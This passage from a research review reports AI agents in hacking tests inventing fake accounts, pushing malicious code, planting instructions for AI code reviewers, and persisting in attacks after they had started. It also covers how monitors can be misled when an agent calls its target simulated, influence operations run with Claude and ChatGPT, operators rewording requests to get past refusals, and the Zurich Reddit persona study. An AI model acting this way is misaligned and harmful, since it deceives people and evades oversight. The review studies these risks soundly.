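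GPT-6 Astra, like Mythos 5, used the July tactic of defending one fake account with another. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026), an earlier report on the same test, describes fake accounts run by the model that argued against accurate security reviews. The model sometimes tried again under a new identity, or submitted harmless contributions before a malicious one. Its prompts had not told it to do any of this. Many runs ended earlier, when it failed to pass a simulated check on new accounts or to get a disposable email address.

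This is good evidence that, in some conditions, agents from more than one company will invent people without being asked. The test recorded the agents' attempts to influence maintainers, but it didn't measure whether the invented people would convince a human maintainer, because another AI system, usually Opus 5, played that role.

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack in AISI's 100 scenarios, but in its re-runs both often continued the one from July. The measures differ, since the re-runs also counted preparation, but it probably also matters that the models in the re-runs inherited an attack in progress. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) draws a similar contrast between the two assessments, saying that recognising harm early made attacks less common but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. We therefore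 can't predict from a low rate of starting attacks how a model will behave if it takes over a task from an agent that has already started one.

### Anthropic's assessment and the newer models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight runs other than the main one, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for that reviewer. Anthropic judged the case about as serious as the earlier one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, but thought the model strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

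Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better. They differ over the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, may have contributed. AISI says it cannot rule out evaluation awareness, a model's stated belief that it is being tested or that its surroundings are simulated.

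Such beliefs can skew the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its targets are fake may be more willing to attack them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs on the 100 scenarios, but the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. AISI's researchers also read transcripts from the July re-runs and thought this suspicion might partly explain why Opus 5.5 held back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack targets it believed were real.

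The two explanations for the newer models could both be true, and AISI's results cannot separate them. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in another set of simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. That is an improvement, but still far above the 0.3% that AISI found for Mythos 5.1 in its own scenarios.

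The two assessments are not fully independent of each other. AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, and AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. AISI has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the transcripts. That review was still to come in late October, when XenoSpectrum covered the two assessments. METR published a different review that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August and does not check the findings about the July attack.

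### Did the model believe its targets were simulated?

An honest mistake about whether the developers were real may have contributed to Mythos 5's behavior in July, but it cannot explain the re-runs on its own. Hacking exercises normally use artificial targets, and the July agent's own summary described the developers as personas. Once a false statement like that enters a summary, the agent reads it as fact every time it resumes work. But AISI had removed this wording from every re-run, and the attacks continued. They also continued when the model said, if asked, that they would harm a real person.

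AISI prefers a second explanation, motivated reasoning, in which the model reached the conclusion that let it continue its task and did not weigh the evidence fairly. The one-sided errors fit this explanation well, but a model that expected every target in an exercise to be artificial would also err in one direction. The change in Mythos 5's answers during the attack is stronger evidence for motivated reasoning, because such an expectation should have weakened as contrary evidence came in.

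Results from before the July incident are also evidence against an honest mistake. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during other reckless or destructive actions, it found signs that the model was aware its actions were transgressive. The model may have represented its targets differently in July, so these results don't settle what happened then.

AISI suspects that training is the cause. If a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, training may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence is indirect, since they lack details of how the companies trained the models. Calling this reasoning "motivated" need not imply that the model wanted anything beyond finishing its task.

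### Mitchell and Hobbhahn

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She compares the incident to reward hacking, an old machine learning problem in which a system finds a shortcut that achieves its stated goal but violates its designers' intentions. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

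Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, draws a different lesson in the same article. He stresses that agents repeatedly took useful-looking routes that their operators had not authorised. Agents from several developers behaved similarly, which suggests to him that the problem is stubborn and not a quirk of one company's training. He says the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't, but he thinks the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

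Both spoke in August, before AISI published its tests, and some of the results support Mitchell. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, but no human was there to answer. It received a standard automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. An operator who set clearer limits and answered questions would probably have prevented many of these attacks.

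Other results are difficult to explain as Mitchell does. All eight models received the same kinds of hacking challenge, so being asked to hack cannot explain why their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes attacked after concluding in its reasoning that the target was out of scope, or that the apparent permission was an automated message.

Six of the eight models, from two developers, tried to deliver an attack at least once, which fits Hobbhahn's view. The low rates of the newest Anthropic models count against his claim that developers can't fix the problem, unless those models behaved well only because they suspected a test. So his disagreement with Mitchell depends partly on why those models behaved well, which is also the unresolved question in AISI's disagreement with Anthropic.

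Mitchell's and AISI's explanations differ less in practice than they seem to. Both describe a system that pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, and neither requires an agent with a secret agenda. Mitchell's points towards better instructions and tighter control by the people in charge. AISI's adds that the model itself needs fixing, because clearer instructions reduced the attacks without eliminating them.

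### The problem for monitors

Motivated reasoning makes agents harder to supervise. Developers often use a second AI to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of harm. If the agent writes that its target is a simulated character whom it may attack, the monitor may accept this and not flag the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic, where the company concluded that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

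They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

The difficulty may be smaller for fake personas than for other attacks. In July the agent misdescribed the maintainer in its reasoning, but it openly recorded its plan to make the second account's comment look independent. A monitor that flagged any attempt to invent a supporter would not have needed to determine whether the target was real. The monitor would fail if the agent also described the invented supporter as something harmless, such as a test account.

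### From hacking tests to ordinary work

The 60% rate for Mythos 5 does not estimate how often deployed agents deceive people. AISI turned off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, told the models to act as hackers in a competition, and generated the scenarios with guidance on which situations were likely to produce unsanctioned attacks. This is a sensible way to study a rare behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges.

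A wider search suggests that serious cases are uncommon. After four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large body of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but the search was for severe incidents and could have missed an agent that posted a single fake endorsement. It also relied on an AI reviewer, which might itself accept a convenient excuse in a transcript.

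An ordinary assistant that has to get a proposal approved or sell a product could be more or less likely than AISI's agents to create fake personas. Nobody has told it to attack anything, and its safeguards are on. But it has less reason to think that the people it writes to are simulated, so a test in which models doubt that their targets are real is a poor guide to what it would do. The lies it could tell are also milder than planting malware. A model that refuses to attack a stranger's computer might still invent a satisfied customer, and AISI's scenarios do not test for this.

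## Influence operations in which people set agents to run fake accounts

In an influence operation, deception is the task a person has assigned, whereas in AISI's tests agents deceived people while pursuing some other goal. These operations therefore provide little evidence of what agents do unasked, but they involve real platforms and real audiences. They differ in how much of the work the AI does. In some, a model only polishes text for accounts that people run by hand. In the most automated, which The New York Times described in September 2026, agents opened accounts, posted and coordinated their messages.

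AI companies often rate the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale does not measure whether anyone believed the content.

### Writing for personas that people ran

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the accounts behind two operations, one Iranian and one Russian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and, under their names, pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, prepare the pitches and write batches of comments for social media. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found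 nearly 100 articles under the seven names, counting reprints, in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI could not identify the operators, but thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire.

The comments drew few likes, views or replies. The articles probably reached more people, since one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody has reported how many people read them. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the outlets. One was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review. The other was the Middle East Monitor in Britain. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and has since taken down their author pages.

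The invented journalists had to convince editors before reaching any readers, and they succeeded at some outlets. An accepted article is a clearer effect than a count of likes, because the editor has done something the operator wanted. We don't know whether the editors would have refused the same articles from someone who admitted to working for an Iranian campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets.

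The Russian operation targeted Latin America and mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI saw signs of a link to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. The operators used a fake identity to control a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people to do its research. These employees wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

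One of those internal reports described the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had yet found. The operators wrote that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. If the operators' account is true, their false identity led a school to hold an event that drew a response from a foreign politician. But the operators also took credit for other events they had not caused, and AI-generated material was a small part of their work.

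In June 2026, OpenAI described two Chinese operations in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. It attributed one to a team that was probably part of a private technology company working for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. It also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and wrote to a YouTuber who had been a police officer in China, encouraging him to criticise America. ChatGPT also supplied code for logging in to accounts automatically and managing their interactions on several platforms.

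The other operation produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs, and its operators appeared to have ties to China's public security system. OpenAI did not give a total number of personas for either operation. It rated the activity Category One and found little or no observable engagement with most of the posts.

The data-centre comments resemble the difficult case of a fake persona that makes a true argument. Some linked to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, and many Americans sincerely hold the same view. A reader could check the price figures, but not whether the worried householder behind a comment existed. OpenAI also had a stake in the debate, since it depends on data centres and these accounts criticised it. That stake doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason not to treat ordinary opponents of data centres as part of the operation.

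Some AI-assisted work was very crude. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The accounts mainly used ChatGPT to write promotional posts. Of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed, 34 were copied from elsewhere online, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026). The campaign's overall reach was limited, though some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

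### A model that chose what each persona did

In April 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial network of more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political leaning, that an operator ran for clients in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operator used Claude to keep the personas consistent and write their replies. Claude also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, depending on the client's political aims.

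These small decisions help make an account believable. A persona that mostly likes posts and occasionally argues looks more like an ordinary user, and less like a bot, than one that comments on every post about one politician. Before language models, somebody had to make each of these choices or write a fixed rule for them. In this network, a person chose the clients and political goals, and the model handled the daily behaviour.

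The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, or hundreds for each persona. This figure counts the people the personas approached, and Anthropic did not say how many responded or changed their minds. None of the content went viral, but the operator seems not to have wanted it to, preferring to promote moderate political positions over a long period. The lack of viral posts is therefore only weak evidence that the network failed, though there is no direct evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic thought the messages were consistent with state-backed campaigns but could not confirm who had paid for them.

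### Nine operations that used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes nine more influence operations, run by operators ranging from governments to a single person in rural Bangladesh.

| Target | Operator | Fake accounts or outlets | Main work given to Claude | Breakout category |
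|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Russian-speaking media coordinator linked to Politology | A radio station acting as a front | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | Four |
| Audiences on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Writing and rewriting articles | Two |
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | About 1,000 X accounts and a news site | Software for targeting voters and running accounts, rewritten news | Two |
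| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and others | Four users supplying Russian state media | No total given | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None given |
| Iran and foreign audiences | Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda institutions | No total given | Campaign plans, persona designs, tailored content | Three |
| Bangladesh | One supporter of the Awami League party | No total given | False headlines and stories in fixed batches | Three |
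| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition group, the MEK | A copy of one real activist, plus Instagram accounts | Live conversations, profiles of individuals, posts | Two |
| Kenya | One unidentified political marketer | No total given | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and the Sudan conflict | A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts and a false human rights group | Reports, speeches, files on officials | Three |

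In most of these cases, Claude worked as a writer, programmer or administrator, and people decided what to say. Several operators kept files of instructions that Claude read at the start of each session. The files contained political doctrine, approved sources, lists of banned words and advice on avoiding detection. This let an operator produce consistent material across hundreds of sessions without the people involved having to coordinate.

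The French agency took different political sides depending on its clients. It sometimes had Claude rewrite one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and signed the results with the names of invented reporters. This is a good example of what Klenk calls careless influence, since the agency used whatever suited the client. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles from the network, in about 20 languages, but saw little sign that real readers had engaged with most of the material it identified.

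In Malaysia, the Turkish company sold its platform as a way to influence elections. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its software made each fake account behave normally for a while before using it for politics, and let the user choose how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views in support of the prime minister. The company's dashboards showed millions of views and likes for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. Even if the figures are accurate, any artificial views among them would make the audience look larger without adding readers.

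An internal report from the operation linked to the United Arab Emirates called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset", although one source funded and coordinated the accounts. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. It is unclear whether the testimony was delivered. In its list of general trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Council, but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

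The MEK case comes closest to using an agent to win over particular people. The operators instructed a shared agent, built on Claude, to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They told the agent it was now that person, and it held live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

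This deception went further than inventing a stranger, because the contacts already trusted the activist and the agent did not have to build credibility slowly, as other personas do. Anthropic did not report what the contacts came to believe or do. The Breakout Scale is also a poor guide to how serious the deception was. The operation as a whole was rated Category Two, partly for material in its own media outlets, and the rating would have been no higher if every contact had believed every message.

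Claude sometimes refused requests, but operators often got around its refusals. When it identified one Malaysian document as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result. In the Central African operation, Claude objected to scoring employees partly on their political loyalty, so the operator relabelled the criterion in neutral terms and kept using it. The operator also wanted to name real individuals as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused outright, and the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources.

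### Agents that ran whole campaigns

The most automated operations on record used models that no company could supervise. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation of 18 September, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. The operators built hundreds of agents from Chinese open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. American officials and security researchers told the Times that the agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off safeguards against creating fake accounts.

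The officials said this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. People still decided to run the campaign and set its purpose, so these agents did not choose to deceive anyone as AISI's agent did. But they did much of the work that human staff used to do for each account.

The Iranian campaign had state backing and targeted Americans. Its personas posed as ordinary residents of major US cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Frenkel and colleagues report that nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026. Some of those followers may have been other fake accounts, and a person who follows an account may never read it. The Times did not report how many personas the Iranian campaign used. It gave less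 detail about the Chinese campaign, which investigators also traced to the state.

Investigators traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. A US official said that its agents created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports a different explanation from IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek, who said that the company was doing defensive research on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. He said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents' comments had not been very successful.

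The disagreement matters for judging how autonomous the agents were. If IntelEye bought the accounts, its agents did not have to pass the kind of registration checks that stopped many of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in AISI's simulations. Posting on both sides of the election could fit IntelEye's explanation, but also a product demonstration or an attempt to inflame an argument. Whatever the purpose, people who read the comments before the election had no way of knowing they were part of an experiment.

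An August report from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, partly supports the Times investigation. Meta identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI. It also described a "technically significant development" in how such operations work, but gave few details. The company said automated systems could now produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement.

### GoLaxy's plans

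Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe what the company called a "Smart Propaganda System" (The Regulatory Review, *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, 2026). Its AI-generated personas would build a psychological profile of each target, adjust their messages in real time and fill search results with fabricated content. An internal dossier covered 117 members of the US Congress. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode with researchers who studied the documents, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) treat the system as part of a shift from crude troll farms to systems built on language models.

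The documents show what GoLaxy wanted to build and whom it had gathered information about, but they are weaker evidence of what it did. The Regulatory Review writes that the accounts "listened, learned, and persuaded", but a file on a politician does not show that a persona ever contacted that politician, much less changed their mind. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote in *Cheap Tricks*, a November study for the network analysis company Graphika, that they had not yet seen compelling evidence of a campaign like the one in the documents. The 2026 agent campaigns had some of the same features, such as agents that run accounts with little supervision, but the reports on them do not describe personas that profile an individual and adapt to that person's replies. The MEK operation did use profiles and live conversation, but on a much smaller scale and under human supervision.

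### Does more output mean more influence?

There is little evidence that these campaigns have large effects. Even officials worried about the 2026 agent campaigns called them crude. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The companies' own assessments support this doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the two Chinese operations it examined had spread meaningfully beyond their own activity, and Anthropic says most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement.

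Ben Nimmo, who investigated these operations for OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI helps operators write and translate more but does not solve their main problem, which is getting credible content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). Suppose an operation publishes 100 posts that get 50 views each, and AI then lets it publish 1,000. If platforms show each of those to only five people, the total stays at 5,000 views.

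Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found a similar pattern in a review of well-known operations, including several from Russia and China. Operators used AI to produce more content faster, but the quality was often low. They published text with broken grammar, profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark, and articles with the prompt left in by mistake. A Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but failed to gain organic engagement, so view counts can overstate an operation's influence.

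One exception in the same study suggests that low engagement can also understate an operation's visibility. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts received minimal engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. People can repeat a claim without liking or sharing the original post.

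The finding about quality may also be going out of date. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* analyzes X accounts that the company attributes to pro-Russian and pro-Chinese operations between 2024 and 2026. The company found that these accounts were behaving more like humans instead of flooding the site with posts. As a contractor that works on detecting such accounts, it has a commercial reason to stress their sophistication. Its finding is still compatible with Graphika's, because operators whose crude accounts get caught have a reason to change their methods. Accounts that look more human are harder to spot, but that doesn't mean more people believe them.

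*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, before and after it began using AI to write articles in 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so using AI to produce more propaganda does not necessarily make it less convincing. Because researchers gave participants the articles to read, the experiment did not measure how many people would have found and read them on the site.

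Volume can also matter when an operation needs only one success. If each pitch from an invented journalist independently has a 1% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 100 pitches is accepted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An acceptance gives the operator access to the outlet's existing audience. This helps explain how the Iranian operation's invented journalists could place so many articles while its comments went almost unnoticed.

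The operations with the best evidence of reach did not rely mainly on autonomous AI. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content, including by radio and global television. Of the nine operations it covered, only the Central African radio operation received a Category Four rating. OpenAI's widest-reaching case depended on people in Latin America and a conventional impersonation. These cases suggest that an established outlet or a trusted institution is still more useful to an operator than large numbers of new accounts. They do not show that giving AI more control reduces reach, because state broadcasters had large audiences before they used AI.

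### Biases in the evidence

An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. Anthropic says it cannot see an operation once it is live, and then relies on public research and information from other companies. Politology appears in both Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's October report, and neither company's own records could have shown all of Politology's work. Neither company can see operators who run open models on their own computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Frenkel and colleagues that no company can intervene to shut such systems down. In its June report, OpenAI said it did not know why the Chinese operators had used ChatGPT when China's strategy for such operations emphasises local open models.

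Several operators also received low ratings partly because Anthropic banned them before they could build an audience. Some might otherwise have spread further. Anthropic selected the nine cases as the most notable and novel, so they show what operators can do but not how often they do it.

The companies have an interest in reporting that an operation was dangerous, which makes their security teams look useful, and in reporting that it reached nobody, which makes their products look safe. Governments have interests too. Frenkel and colleagues relied heavily on officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, and some of them feared that similar campaigns would target American voters in the November midterm elections. The officials' claims about how the agents worked may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check them without the accounts or technical records. Such checks matter because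 IntelEye gave a different explanation of where its accounts came from.

Internal documents are good evidence of what an operator intended but a poor measure of its success, because operators tend to exaggerate. Employees want to impress their superiors and companies want to impress clients, as the false credit claimed in the Russian reports and the unverified figures in the Malaysian dashboards suggest. The same caution applies to GoLaxy's descriptions of its own product.

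Successful operations may also go unseen. The accounts in Graphika's study were easy to find because they were sloppy, and, as with the case reports, deceptions that work are less likely to come to light. This is a serious gap, but it doesn't justify assuming that there are many hidden successes. It matters more for private deception than for campaigns to change national opinion, which must reach so many people that investigators have a fair chance of noticing them. An agent that deceives one editor, official or activist in private messages could succeed without leaving any public trace.

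More regular reporting would reduce some of these biases. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI companies should make threat reporting routine, as social media companies did over the past decade. Consistent reports would let researchers follow operations over time and give other companies leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. But even regular reports on accounts and engagement would not measure what people came to believe after encountering the personas.

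## Experiments on whether hidden AI personas change minds

Experiments can measure whether people changed their minds, which the follower counts in reports on influence operations don't show. In the most relevant experiment, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, between November 2024 and March 2025. They told nobody on the forum that AI had written the comments.

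People on r/changemyview post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply persuades the poster to reconsider, they award it a "delta". Deltas give researchers a public record of which comments shifted somebody's view.

### How the Zurich experiment worked

The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), shadow bans hid the posts of 21 accounts from everyone else within two weeks, while the other 13 stayed active.

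*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' extended abstract, describes the procedure. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. The system then produced 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after at least ten minutes. AI wrote all the comments, and a member of the team read each one.

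The conditions differed in what the model had to work with. In the personalised condition, a separate model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The results were:

| Condition | What the model had | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the guessed attributes | 18% | 13% to 25% |
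| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, and training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | – | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The accounts also made up identities and personal experiences. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators listed comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

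In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission, and found that 657 (43%) made a first-person claim to some identity. Only 4% of the comments cited formal credentials, but 65% appealed to personal experience that no model could have had. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels by hand.

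### What the deltas can tell us

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, from real users who did not know they were being studied. But the researchers randomised posts between the three AI conditions, not between AI and human commenters. The human baseline includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly, while each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 candidates before it was posted.

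The abstract compares the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, which partly answers this objection. The personalised condition ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th among experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers also say the results held after they allowed for how quickly the AI replied.

Another weakness is that the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 the AI had commented on. If the three groups were about the same size, about 70 comments earned deltas, or 15% of the 478. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned one, the rate would be about 7%, still more than twice the human baseline. The AI's advantage over the average commenter is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

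A delta is also a modest kind of persuasion. It means a poster said publicly, on a forum meant to reward open-mindedness, that an argument made them reconsider. No one checked a month later what these posters believed.

The biggest limitation for our question is that the study did not test the invented identities. A fake persona can change someone's mind in three ways:

- **Argument:** the message contains a reason that would have moved the reader whoever had written it.
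- **Claimed identity:** the reader gives the message extra weight because a nurse, a neighbour or a survivor seems to have written it.
- **False consensus:** the reader gives it extra weight because several independent people seem to agree.

Argument works just as well in open persuasion. Only the other two depend on deception, so the case for treating personas as a manipulation risk has to rest on them. The Zurich experiment mixed argument with claimed identity. No condition required or forbade the model to claim an identity, so the 17% and 18% could be due entirely to good arguments.

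The released comments can't settle this, because the archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to. Even comparing deltas for comments with and without an invented identity would be hard to interpret, since the model chose when to claim one. For example, it may have posed as a trauma counsellor mainly in discussions where authors were already wavering.

The model trained on the forum's own successful comments should have sounded most like a regular member, but it did about half as well as the generic one. This counts slightly against the importance of blending in, though the two were also different models, so style may not be the reason.

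### The ethical dispute

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI content. They asked the researchers to apologize and not to publish the results, and filed a complaint with the university. On 26 April they told the forum's users about the experiment.

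The main objection was that people had become research subjects without their consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must normally be told about a study's risks, even when these are low, because taking part is a service to others. The researchers had also profiled users from their posting histories. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for this step, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

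Other critics worried about damage to the forum as a whole. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its job if they didn't. Her worry matches the earlier worked example, in which the mere possibility of sockpuppets made honest endorsements count for less.

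The researchers argued that the deception was essential because people who know that an AI is trying to persuade them may behave differently, and real manipulators give no warning. They also argued that r/changemyview was an unusually ethical place for such a test because its users ask for arguments against their own views. They said they had checked every comment for harm.

This argument has some merit. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That design is much safer, but it can't show how unsuspecting people respond to a live account. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, though she thought the researchers should have engaged with the community when planning the study.

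The defence is much weaker for the invented identities. The researchers had to hide that an AI wrote the comments to answer their question, but the AI didn't need to pretend to be a rape victim. No condition tested the effect of such claims, so the researchers learned nothing about it. They could have told the model to argue without inventing a life story, which would have made the results cleaner and the study less offensive.

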